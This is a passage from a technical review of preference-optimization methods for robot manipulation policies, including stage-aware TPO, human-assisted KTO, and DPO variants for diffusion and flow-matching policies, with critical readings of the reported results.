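- Placing ends when the robot has released the object and it rests stably in the goal region.

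Other tasks have other stages. To stand a peg upright, for example, the robot must reach, grasp, lift and turn it.

The method then compares reaching with reaching, grasping with grasping, and so on. It compares a stage only if the robot completed the previous one, so a failed grasp provides no comparison for transport or placing. For stage $k$ with $T_k$ steps, the score is the average log-ratio of its actions minus a cost $\ell_k$ with weight $\lambda$:

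$$\hat q_k(\zeta) = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{stage }k}\delta_t \;-\; \lambda\,\ell_k(\zeta)$$

The loss applies the logistic function to each of the $K$ stages separately and averages the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STA-TPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\hat q_k(\zeta_w)-\hat q_k(\zeta_l))\big)\Big]$$

STA-TPO gives short stages more influence than TPO with averaging does. Suppose the preferred attempt spends 30 steps reaching, 10 grasping, 20 transporting and 10 placing. In TPO with averaging, each of the 70 actions has the same weight. In STA-TPO, each stage has the same total weight, so at the start of training a grasping action counts three times as much as a reaching action. The policy also can't satisfy the loss for grasping by changing how it reaches, because each stage has its own margin.

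The labels are still coarse, though. In the published algorithm, every stage of the failed attempt counts as rejected, even a perfect reach. This does little harm if both attempts reached in nearly the same way, because their gradients mostly cancel. But if the successful attempt reached from the left and the failed one from the right, the loss trains the policy to avoid reaching from the right, even if that approach was good.

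Xu and colleagues add the cost $\ell_k$ to distinguish degrees of success. It is the average distance over the stage, from gripper to object during reaching and grasping and from object to goal during transport and placing. The cost depends only on the recording, not on the network's weights, so it can't change which stage training favors. It only shifts the margin, which changes how strongly the pair affects training. Suppose the log-ratios are still zero and the rejected grasp has a higher cost, enough to shift the margin by 1. With the formula as printed, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so a pair with a clearer difference affects training less. Xu and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which training concentrates on the stages where the attempts differ most. Reversing the sign of the cost would raise the factor to 0.73, so either the formula or the description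 seems to contain an error.

They tested the method on OpenVLA and on π0.5, the successor to π0, with 50 preference pairs per task. The SimplerEnv pairs came from Octo's attempts, so they show another policy's mistakes. ManiSkill3 is a second simulator, in which a robot stacks, pushes and pulls cubes and stands a peg upright. The table shows average success rates, in percent, over four tasks in each simulator.

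| Policy and simulator | SFT | TPO | STA-TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 |

STA-TPO beat TPO in all four rows, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Most of the 7.7-point gain, for OpenVLA on SimplerEnv, came from stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. OpenVLA gained an average of 3.2 points on the other three tasks. Stacking requires precise placement, and a breakdown by stage showed the largest improvements in grasping, placing and turning the peg upright, which is where the method should help. With π0.5, TPO did worse than SFT in both simulators, so STA-TPO's gain over SFT was only 3.4 points in one and 2.1 in the other.

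Xu and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps and reported the best of about 50, which inflates the success rates for both preference methods. The comparison between the two is fairer, but the methods differ in both the division into stages and the cost term, so it can't separate the effects of these changes. A later round of reinforcement learning raised success much more than either preference loss did.

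In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) grade partial successes more directly. Their rules also divide a task into phases, and a failed attempt earns a credit between 0 and 1 for how far it got. The completed phases receive this credit as their reward, and the phase in which the attempt failed receives 0. Training then converts each reward $r$ into a label $2r-1$ and discourages actions with negative labels. In a task with four equally weighted phases, an attempt that fails at grasping might earn a credit of 0.35. Its grasping then gets a label of −1 and its successful reaching a label of −0.3, so training still discourages the reaching, but less than the grasping.

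### Labelling single actions

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) assign labels to individual actions in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. Their method, introduced in June 2025, is called HAPO or APO depending on the version of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS as *Human-Assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*.

An operator watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. A program marks the $K=10$ actions before the takeover as undesirable. All other actions count as desirable, including the operator's corrections and the policy's earlier actions in the attempt, so a good reach keeps its desirable label even if the grasp went wrong.

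Each camera image appears with only one action, so these labels don't form the pairs that DPO compares. Xia and colleagues instead use Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a loss for language models that needs only a good or bad label on each sample.

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this into a training loss by replacing the original value curve with the logistic function, which has a similar shape and is easier to optimize. In the version that Xia and colleagues use, an action $a$ in response to observation $o$ has the utility

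$$v(o,a)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(o,a)-z_0\big) & \text{if } a \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_0-r_\theta(o,a)\big) & \text{if } a \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta(o,a)$ is the log-ratio of a single action, as in TPO, and the reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training maximizes the average utility. Ethayarajh and colleagues also multiply the difference between $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ by a factor $\beta$, which Xia and colleagues omit. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of desirable and undesirable samples.

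DPO compares the log-ratio of a preferred behaviour with that of a particular rejected behaviour. KTO has no such pair, so it compares each log-ratio with the reference point $z_0$, the average log-ratio over everything the policy might do. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, $z_0$ rises, and a desirable action has to gain more probability to reach the same utility. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require many samples from the policy. *SLIME* (2026) notes that KTO estimates it from mismatched outputs in a training batch, and Xia and colleagues do the same by pairing observations with actions that belong to other observations. The policy would often never choose these actions in that situation, so the estimate is rough.

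KTO also differs from DPO on samples that the policy gets badly wrong. KTO's gradient for one sample is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u=r_\theta-z_0$. This factor peaks at 0.25 when $u=0$ and drops to about 0.045 when $u$ is 3 or −3. If a desirable action has become much less likely than under the reference policy, its gradient is therefore close to zero, while DPO's gradient is largest for badly ranked pairs. KTO's small gradient limits the damage from wrong labels, but only later in training, because every sample starts with $u=0$ and has full influence.

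In language experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO, and could match it even after they removed up to 90% of the desirable examples. This tolerance for imbalance is useful on robots, where a recording of several hundred actions may contain ten bad ones. Xia and colleagues also balance each training batch, using 50% expert actions, 25% human corrections and 25% failure actions.

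### Accounting for physical error

Unlike a language model's word tokens, OpenVLA's action tokens are ordered bins on a scale. If the correct movement falls in bin 130, choosing bin 131 makes almost no physical difference, while choosing bin 30 could send the gripper far off course. The log-probability of bin 130 doesn't show which of these two wrong bins the policy favours.

Xia and colleagues address this by adjusting the weights. For each sample $i$ in a batch, they convert the policy's predicted tokens back into a movement and measure the absolute error $l_i$ between it and the recorded one. They then compute the sample's share of the total error and set the weights from it:

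$$w_i=\frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j},\qquad \lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

A desirable action gets more weight if the policy is still far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight if the policy is still close to it. Suppose the constants $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ are both 5. A sample with 30% of the batch's error then gets a weight of 0.78 if desirable and 0.22 if undesirable. For a sample with 2% of the error, the weights are 0.10 and 0.90.

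This only partly corrects the mismatch. The weights set how much each sample counts, but within each sample the loss still treats bins 131 and 30 as equally wrong. Because each weight depends on a sample's share of the batch's error, the weights don't reflect whether the errors are large or small overall.

Xia and colleagues exclude the gripper token from the penalty on undesirable actions. The gripper usually stays open or closed for many steps, so penalizing its state along with a bad arm movement would often be wrong. But if the mistake was closing the gripper too early, the loss can't penalize it directly, and the policy has to learn the right timing from desirable examples.

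### The RoboMimic comparison

For the main test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 300 expert demonstrations for each of four RoboMimic tasks, then collected 50 attempts per task with human interventions. They report 50 test trials on each of three random seeds. They compared against two baselines that don't use preferences. DAgger imitates the corrections along with the demonstrations, and Sirius does the same but gives extra weight to the human interventions. Success rates are in percent.

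| Task | Base policy | DAgger | Sirius | DPO | TPO | KTO | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 44 | 42 | 34 | 52 | 54 | 48 | 60 |
| Stack three | 46 | 50 | 52 | 46 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| Three-piece assembly | 44 | 36 | 34 | 28 | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| Square | 28 | 28 | 38 | 22 | 18 | 32 | 32 |
| Printed mean | 40.5 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 37.0 | 41.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 |

HAPO gained 7.5 percentage points over the base policy, while imitating the corrections brought no average gain. The evidence for the reweighting is weaker. The four KTO results average 44.5%, not the 43.5% printed in the paper, so the reweighting added 3.5 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from the coffee task, and the reweighting made no difference on two of the four tasks.

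The number of trials is also uncertain. All 28 success rates are even percentages, which 50 trials each would always produce but 150 trials often would not. With 50 trials per task, the difference between two methods' four-task averages has a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than the gap between HAPO and KTO. With 150 trials, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the gap would still be inconclusive.

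DPO's last place reveals little about how it would do with real failures. Xia and colleagues had no real preference pairs, so they made the rejected actions by adding Gaussian noise to the base policy's predictions. Random noise around a reasonable movement doesn't resemble the mistakes a policy makes, such as consistently closing the gripper on empty air. Xia and colleagues themselves attribute the result to this lack of real errors. The comparison therefore shows that artificial mistakes are a poor substitute for real ones.

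When a real robot arm had to fit a square part onto a peg, HAPO succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, TPO in 15, and DAgger and the base policy in 13 each. After the researchers moved the peg, HAPO succeeded 11 times, TPO 8, the base policy 5 and DAgger 2. These trials are too few to show that HAPO is better than TPO, but the direction of the difference matches the simulation results.

### Where did the fault begin?

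Finer labels give the policy more information per attempt, provided that they are correct. On the real arm, which takes 20 actions per second, HAPO's window of ten actions covers half a second. If the operator needs a full second to notice a bad grasp and take over, the bad grasp falls outside the window and is labeled desirable. Training then reinforces the mistake and penalizes actions that followed it. If a cautious operator takes over before anything has gone wrong, the policy instead learns to avoid ten harmless actions.

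A bad rule for assigning blame can be worse than a coarse label because more data may not correct its errors. TPO's errors are partly random and shrink as the number of pairs grows, but if operators always react late, every new recording repeats the same error. STA-TPO is less prone to this problem because it rejects every stage that the failed attempt reached, though this also makes it less precise.

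Chen and colleagues measured how accurately such rules locate a failure. For each of 192 failed attempts in simulation, they reset the simulator to states along the attempt and let the policy continue, which showed the phase in which it lost its ability to recover. Their own rule, which uses hand-written phases and the simulator's exact object positions, identified the correct phase in 78.1% of the attempts. Always naming the most common phase was correct in 52.1%, more than a rule based on distance to the goal (46.4%) or one based on step counts (41.2%). Even the best rule missed the critical moment by a median of 19 steps, nearly twice the length of HAPO's window, although the two robots run at different speeds.

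Localization accuracy appears to matter for the trained policy. With the same training method, success rates under unseen conditions were 72.2% with the phase rule, 60.0% with the distance rule and 56.7% with the step-count rule. The rules also grade successful attempts differently, so better localization may not explain the whole difference.

Assigning blame is difficult partly because "where the fault began" has several meanings. *ProTracer* (2026) defines the onset of a failure as the earliest deviation after which the robot never returns to a successful course. But if the robot keeps trying to grasp without success, its rules place the onset when a time limit expires, long after the first bad attempt. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) separates the last normal state, the uncertain onset, the first sufficient evidence and the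 later confirmation. For instance, when a closed gripper moves away and the object stays on the table, the recording proves that the grasp was empty, but the robot made the error earlier.

Learned models can replace hand-written rules for assigning credit and blame. *OGPO* (2026) gives a vision-language model the first, middle and last images of each segment in a failed attempt and asks whether the robot reached the segment's subgoal. Three images may be enough to judge the result, but they can easily miss the moment a grip began to slip. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a learned model of task progress locates the bad segment around a human intervention. On a real insertion task, success after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 60% without the module that contains this step, and to 80% without the preference loss. Because the module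 also corrects the estimated values of actions, it is unclear how much of the drop to 60% came from losing the localization step.

Another way is to build the comparison at a chosen state, as Wu and colleagues do with their per-state pairs. *AVERT-VLN* (2026), on robot navigation, traces a failure back to the last point that a monitor judged sound and pairs the robot's decision there with a corrected one. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) does not search for the fault. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps predicting actions without executing them, and the method pairs each prediction with the actions the operator then took. Both sides of the pair start from the same observation, so the method needs no window before the takeover. However, these pairs contain no information about the actions that made the operator step in.

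## How is the loss computed for diffusion and flow-matching policies?

All the preference losses described so far contain the log-probability of a recorded action. Diffusion and flow-matching policies don't output this number, and calculating it is impractical for both, though for different reasons.

A diffusion policy turns noise into an action in $N$ steps. Write $A^N$ for the initial noise, $A^0$ for the finished action chunk and $A^k$ for the versions in between. Each step draws the next version from a Gaussian distribution whose centre the network sets, so the probability of one complete chain is a simple product:

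$$\pi_\theta(A^{0:N}\mid O) = p(A^N)\prod_{k=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(A^{k-1}\mid A^k,O)$$

However, infinitely many chains end in the same action. The probability of the action is the integral over all of them, which no practical method can compute exactly for a large network.

A flow-matching policy follows a single path to each action, so an exact formula exists. If the path that ends in $A$ starts from the noise $\epsilon$ and passes through the points $\tilde A^\tau$, then

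$$\log\pi_\theta(A\mid O) = \log p(\epsilon) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(\tilde A^\tau,O)\,d\tau$$

The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta$ measures how quickly neighbouring paths spread apart, which lowers the probability density. Evaluating the integral requires tracing the path back from the recorded action to the noise and, at every step, differentiating the network's output with respect to the hundreds of numbers in an action chunk. DPO would need to do this for both actions in a pair, then differentiate the result again to train the network. *FlowCPO* (2026) describes this amount of computation as prohibitive during training.

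### From denoising chains to denoising errors

Diffusion models for images raise the same problem. Wallace and colleagues worked around it in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. In September 2024, *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues) adapted the Diffusion-DPO derivation to robot policies.

Ordinary diffusion training uses a lower bound in place of the log-probability. Raising this bound is good enough for imitation. But DPO also subtracts the log-probability of the rejected action, and reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the probability falls. The derivation therefore needs more steps than substituting the bound into the DPO loss.

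It starts by giving a score to whole chains instead of finished actions. The reward of an action is then the average score of the chains that could have produced it. Repeating the DPO derivation with chains in place of behaviours gives this loss for one pair:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(A_w^{0:N})-D(A_l^{0:N})\big]\Big),\qquad D(A^{0:N})=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A^{0:N}\mid O)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A^{0:N}\mid O)}$$

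The average is over the chains by which the policy would reach the two recorded actions. Sampling those chains is hard because the policy runs from noise to action and can't easily run from a given action back to noise. The second step replaces them with chains from the forward noising process used in training, which adds noise to the recorded action. Shan and colleagues justify this by arguing that a policy that has converged on its training data should denoise along roughly the same chains, and that their regularizer keeps it from moving far away.

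The logarithm of a chain's probability is a sum of $N$ terms, one for each step of the chain. Computing all of them at every update would be slow, so the third step picks one noise level $k$ at random. This changes the loss, because the average over $k$ is now taken outside $-\log\sigma$ rather than inside it. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the new loss is at least as large as the old one by Jensen's inequality, so training minimizes an upper bound on the old loss.

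Finally, if a program knows both the clean action and its noisy version, it also knows the ideal distribution for the next denoising step, which is a Gaussian. The policy's own step is a Gaussian of the same width, so the two differ only in their centres, and the squared distance between the centres is proportional to the error in predicting the noise. Write $d_\theta(A)=\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^k,k)\rVert^2$ for that error under the trained policy and $d_{\text{ref}}(A)$ for the same error under the reference policy. The result is

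$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diff-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{k,\varepsilon}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta_k\big[(d_{\text{ref}}(A_w)-d_\theta(A_w))-(d_{\text{ref}}(A_l)-d_\theta(A_l))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The factor $\beta_k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level, though researchers usually set it to a constant. The loss falls when the policy removes noise from the preferred action more accurately than the reference does, or from the rejected action less accurately. The errors for both actions are computed with the same squared-error calculation as in ordinary training.

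The result is an upper bound only on the loss left after the second step. Replacing the policy's chains with the noising process can raise or lower the loss, and this approximation becomes less accurate as preference training moves the policy away from its data.

### Forward and reverse KL

FKPD, by Shan and colleagues, keeps the difference of denoising errors but changes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It replaces DPO's reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the new policy's actions, with the forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference policy's actions.

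Suppose a reference policy pushes a block from the left or the right equally often and rams it head-on once in 10,000 attempts. A new policy that always pushes from the left has a reverse KL of 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it never pushes from the right, which the reference often does. Another new policy rams the block in 10% of attempts and splits the rest evenly between left and right. Its reverse KL is 0.60 because it often rams the block, which the reference almost never does, while its forward KL is only 0.10. By this reasoning, reverse KL should protect better against strange actions.

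Shan and colleagues claim the opposite, and their experiments support the claim. The explanation is how each penalty enters the loss. In Diffusion-DPO, the reverse KL appears only as the reference policy's denoising errors on the two actions. These errors don't depend on the weights being trained, so they shift the margin but don't keep the policy close to the reference. The loss can fall while the policy gets worse at denoising both actions, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

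The forward KL splits into a constant and a term that the policy can change:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(A\mid O)\big]$$

The reference policy learned to imitate a dataset, so actions from that dataset can stand in for samples from the reference. What remains is the log-probability of the dataset's actions, which is the imitation objective again. Here the ordinary lower bound is enough, because the log-probability appears only with a plus sign in the training objective. The forward penalty therefore amounts to continued imitation of the original data. With $\bar d_\theta$ for the average denoising error over the dataset, and apart from an optional constant, the FKPD loss is

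$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FKPD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\rho\big[d_\theta(A_l)-d_\theta(A_w)-\mu\,\bar d_\theta\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The loss does not include the reference policy's errors. Shan and colleagues put the imitation term inside the logistic function because this made its weight $\mu$ easier to tune. As a side effect, the gradients of both the imitation and preference terms shrink once a pair's margin is large.

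The table compares the two penalties by how much preference training changed each policy's performance, as a percentage of its starting level. The first three tasks are simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World, scored by success rate. The last three come from D4RL, where simulated bodies learn to walk, hop or run.

| Task | Forward KL (FKPD) | Reverse KL | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40.0 | +21.7 | −42.1 |
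| Open a drawer | +47.2 | +6.9 | −73.7 |
| Press a button | +58.6 | +60.9 | −100.0 |
| Walker | +75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper | +64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
| Half-cheetah | +14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

With reverse KL, preference training made all three walking and running policies worse. Shan and colleagues also tracked the denoising errors on two of these tasks, opening a drawer and the walker. With reverse KL or no penalty, the policy ranked more pairs correctly as training went on, but its errors on preferred and rejected segments both rose. With forward KL, both errors stayed roughly level. The experiment is therefore evidence that a diffusion policy needs an explicit imitation term during preference training, more than it is a comparison of the two divergences.

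The policies in these tests were small. Each learned a single task from the state of the simulated body, without images or language, and its network had two residual blocks with 256 hidden units. A program generated the preference labels by comparing 64-step segments and choosing the one with less regret, as estimated by a separately trained agent. On the larger Meta-World dataset, with 20,000 segments, FKPD averaged a 71.3% success rate across six tasks, compared with 67.9% for the contrastive loss described earlier and 51.4% for imitating only the preferred segments. The contrastive baseline used a simple Gaussian policy, so the gap of 3.4 percentage points combines the effects of the loss and the architecture.

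Shan and colleagues say that FKPD beat the contrastive loss on five of six D4RL movement datasets, but their table shows it ahead on four. On these tasks, they also used a learned critic to filter out poor actions before execution. On two tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, FKPD scored 53.1 and 56.5, against 76.3 and 75.1 for the contrastive loss.

### The flow-matching surrogate

The flow-matching error that Wu and colleagues use in place of a log-probability comes from Flow-DPO, a method for video generators. For a single action, they define

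$$\ell_\theta(O,A)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,O)-(A-\epsilon)\rVert^2,\qquad r_\theta(O,A)=\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(O,A)-\ell_\theta(O,A)\big)$$

The first expression is the ordinary flow-matching loss. The second is the implicit reward, which is positive if the trained policy reconstructs the action better than the reference does. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma$ of the preferred action's reward minus the rejected action's reward.

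With $\beta=2$ and a reference error of 0.50 for both actions, suppose the policy's error partway through training is 0.45 for the preferred action and 0.56 for the rejected one. The rewards are 0.05 and −0.06, so the margin is 0.11 and the loss is 0.64, down from 0.69 at the start. If the errors were 0.55 and 0.66 instead, the rewards would be −0.05 and −0.16. The margin and the loss would be the same, even though the policy would reconstruct both actions worse than it did at the start. To counter this, Wu and colleagues add a proximal regularizer that penalizes rewards far from zero.

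Rewards based on squared error also have a limit that log-probabilities don't. The error can't fall below zero, so the preferred action's reward in this example can't exceed 0.50. An implied preference of 95% requires a margin of 2.94, so at least 2.44 would have to come from raising the rejected action's error to nearly six times its starting value. Strong preferences under this loss therefore come mostly from increasing the error on rejected actions.

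How soon training reaches that stage depends on $\beta$, which varies widely between papers. Of the two robot studies discussed below, one uses 0.1 and the other uses values between 10 and 20, while Shan and colleagues set their equivalent, $\rho$, to 500. These numbers aren't comparable, because each paper scales its errors differently and folds different constants into $\beta$. At 0.1, errors like those in the example would give a margin of about 0.01. The logistic function is almost a straight line there, so the loss gives well-ranked and badly ranked pairs nearly the same weight. DPO then loses the adaptive weighting that distinguishes it from simply subtracting one error from the other.

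The error $\ell_\theta$ is an average over all noise levels and noise samples, which training can only estimate. *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws one flow time $\tau$ and one noise sample per pair and reuses them for both actions and both policies. Some combinations of time and noise are much harder than others, but because the draw is shared, this difficulty largely cancels when one error is subtracted from another. With separate draws, a rejected action could look better than the preferred one just because it received an easier noise sample.

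### What the substitution loses

A policy's error at reconstructing an action and its probability of producing that action are different quantities. Han, Sun and Lin (2026), in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, derive the exact gap between them. For the trained policy and the reference,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid O)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid O)} = \ell_{\text{ref}}(O,A)-\ell_\theta(O,A)-\Delta G$$

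plus a boundary term that vanishes in the limit. The residual $\Delta G$ depends on how the velocity field relates to the slope of the log-probability at each point between noise and action. It is zero when the two policies are identical, so the surrogate is exact at the start of training. Nothing in the loss keeps it at zero afterwards.

Their counterexample adds a rotation to the velocity field of a two-dimensional policy whose actions follow a round Gaussian distribution. Every path now swirls around the centre on its way from noise to action, but the probability of every finished action stays the same. With a rotation of strength 1 and the ordinary flow-matching loss, the reconstruction error still rises by 0.67 for an action at the centre and by 1.00 for an action one unit away. If the central action is the preferred one, then with $\beta=2$ the margin grows by 0.33, which improves the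 preference loss without changing the robot's behaviour.

Han and colleagues also measured the gap between the flow-matching error and the true negative log-likelihood on artificial distributions with known probabilities. After ordinary training, the gap averaged 0.8 in one dimension and 19.4 in 32 dimensions. For comparison, a chunk of 50 robot actions has several hundred dimensions. Weighting the error differently across flow times cut the average gap to 0.2 in one dimension and 3.0 in 32, but that correction is only valid for a policy trained to its optimum on fixed data, so it doesn't help during preference training.

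An inaccurate surrogate can still be useful. Han and colleagues ran a form of reinforcement learning that uses the same differences of errors. In 32 dimensions it reached a reward of 0.91 even though the estimated log-ratios were off by more than 1,000 on average, so the direction of the updates was evidently good enough. Refreshing the reference policy helped, and no run that kept the original reference throughout reached 0.9. DPO normally keeps its reference fixed, although its loss differs from the one they tested.

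The substitution also removes DPO's guarantee that the optimal policy only reweights behaviours the reference can already produce. When a token-based policy lowers the probability of one bin, the probability moves to the other available bins. But training a velocity field to be wrong near a rejected action sends the paths elsewhere, possibly to a region with no demonstrated actions. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) call this manifold drift in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, a paper with the same first author. On their toy benchmark, Flow-DPO scored 0.63 alone and 0.86 with added imitation of the preferred samples. They expect drift to be more dangerous in robots than in images, but they tested only toy data and images.

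### One loss for two kinds of VLA

*CrossVLA* (Liu, May 2026) applies DPO to both OpenVLA and π0.5, so the main difference between the two is how probabilities are computed. OpenVLA's probabilities come directly from its tokens. For π0.5, Liu averages the velocity error over four flow times (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875), with a small random shift, and uses the negative of this average as the log-probability. Fixing the noise sample makes the value reproducible, so the trained policy and the reference are evaluated under the same conditions.

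Training used about 200 pairs for each of the four LIBERO task groups and ran for at most 500 steps. The pairs came from the starting policy's attempts, with noise added to the actions. The table shows success rates in percent. "Published" is the score each model's developers reported for the SFT policy, and "rerun" is the score Liu obtained for the same policy.

| Task group | OpenVLA published | OpenVLA rerun | OpenVLA + DPO | π0.5 published | π0.5 rerun | π0.5 + DPO |
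|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7 | 72 | 74.7 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Object | 88.4 | 56 | 76.0 | 98.2 | 98 | 98 |
| Goal | 79.2 | 70 | 78.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Long | 53.7 | 53 | 64.0 | 92.4 | 94 | 94 |
| Mean | 76.5 | 62.8 | 73.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Liu reports a gain of 1.15 percentage points for π0.5, measured against the published scores, and 10.4 points for OpenVLA, measured against the rerun. π0.5 did not improve on the rerun in any of the four groups, and OpenVLA after DPO scored 3.3 points below the published result for OpenVLA before DPO. Liu attributes the low OpenVLA rerun scores to different decoding settings, so the rerun is the fairer baseline for both models.

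On that baseline, the π0.5 result shows that 500 steps of DPO with the surrogate did no visible damage. It can't show a benefit, because the policy was already close to 100% and Liu tested it only 50 times per group. OpenVLA's gain is more substantial, but the rerun used one random seed for the simulator and the trained policy's score pools three. A second DPO-trained version, with a different kind of adapter, scored 62% on Object with the first seed and 75% with the other two, so the seeds may differ in difficulty. (Liu also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on one task group and found that it did worse than DPO.)

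Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence that training on the surrogate can improve a flow-matching VLA. They wanted robots to cope with the delay between taking an image and acting on it, so they treated action chunks generated from a later image as preferred and chunks generated from an outdated image as rejected. Their loss adds an imitation term to the flow-matching version of DPO. On LIBERO, it raised the average success rate of a VLA called GR00T N1.7 over four delays from 74.2% to 85.8%. A control that only imitated the preferred chunks scored 2.9 points lower on average and 7.4 points lower at the longest delay, but it did better at the shortest delay. Most of the gain therefore came from better target actions, and the comparison with rejected chunks added a smaller amount. With 500 attempts per task group and delay, the 2.9-point average difference is too large to be chance in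 the test trials.

### Three losses for folding clothes

*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, February 2026) compared several diffusion losses on real robots. Two small arms folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles. For each style, a policy trained on 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold and 60 of an unwanted one. The reference policy had been trained on 100 demonstrations of the third style.

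Moletta and colleagues tested the diffusion versions of DPO and KTO, along with two other losses. Relative preference optimization (RPO) compares each preferred demonstration with all the rejected ones in the training batch, giving more weight to those with camera images similar to its own. Their own method, RKO, applies this kind of similarity weighting to KTO. The baseline was a plain diffusion policy trained only on the preferred demonstrations. Each policy made ten attempts per style and was scored from 0 to 1 on the share of pick and place actions it got right. The table gives averages over the three styles.

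| Garment | Plain diffusion | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Sleeves | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| T-shirt | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

RKO scored above the plain policy on all nine folds, but DPO scored below it on four and slightly below it on average, so the results don't support Moletta and colleagues' statement that preference methods consistently outperformed the plain policy. The difference between two methods' overall means has a standard error of about 0.05, so RKO's lead of 0.13 over the plain policy is probably real, while its lead of 0.03 over KTO could easily be chance. RKO also needs a minimum amount of data. With only 20 wanted demonstrations of one trouser fold, it did worst of all the methods.

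Part of the advantage over the plain policy may come from data. The preference methods started from a policy already trained on 100 demonstrations with the same garment, and they also used the 60 unwanted ones. The plain policy started from a model trained on a separate folding task. A control trained to imitate the wanted folds from the same starting point as the preference methods would have separated the two effects.

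DPO's weak result has several possible causes. The preferred and rejected demonstrations came from separate recordings with different camera images, so the normalizing terms in DPO don't cancel. The researchers also tested the checkpoint with the largest reward difference between preferred and rejected demonstrations, but Shan and colleagues found that this difference can grow while the policy gets worse at both.

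The printed formulas also seem to have sign errors. As written, the DPO loss would give the most weight to pairs the policy already ranks correctly, and the KTO loss would make the wanted folds less likely. The KTO policies did learn the wanted folds, so the code presumably has the right signs for KTO, but we can't tell from the results whether it does for DPO.

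## How do people supply the comparisons?

In the clothes-folding experiments by Moletta and colleagues, people had to demonstrate both wanted and unwanted folds. Other methods save effort by letting the policy produce the bad behaviour, and sometimes the good behaviour too. A person either ranks recordings of the policy's attempts or takes control when an attempt goes wrong.

### Ranking recorded attempts

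Ranking requires no skill at operating a robot, but it is slow. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day. Their method, representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL), collects 20 rankings from a person and trains a reward model that produces the rest.

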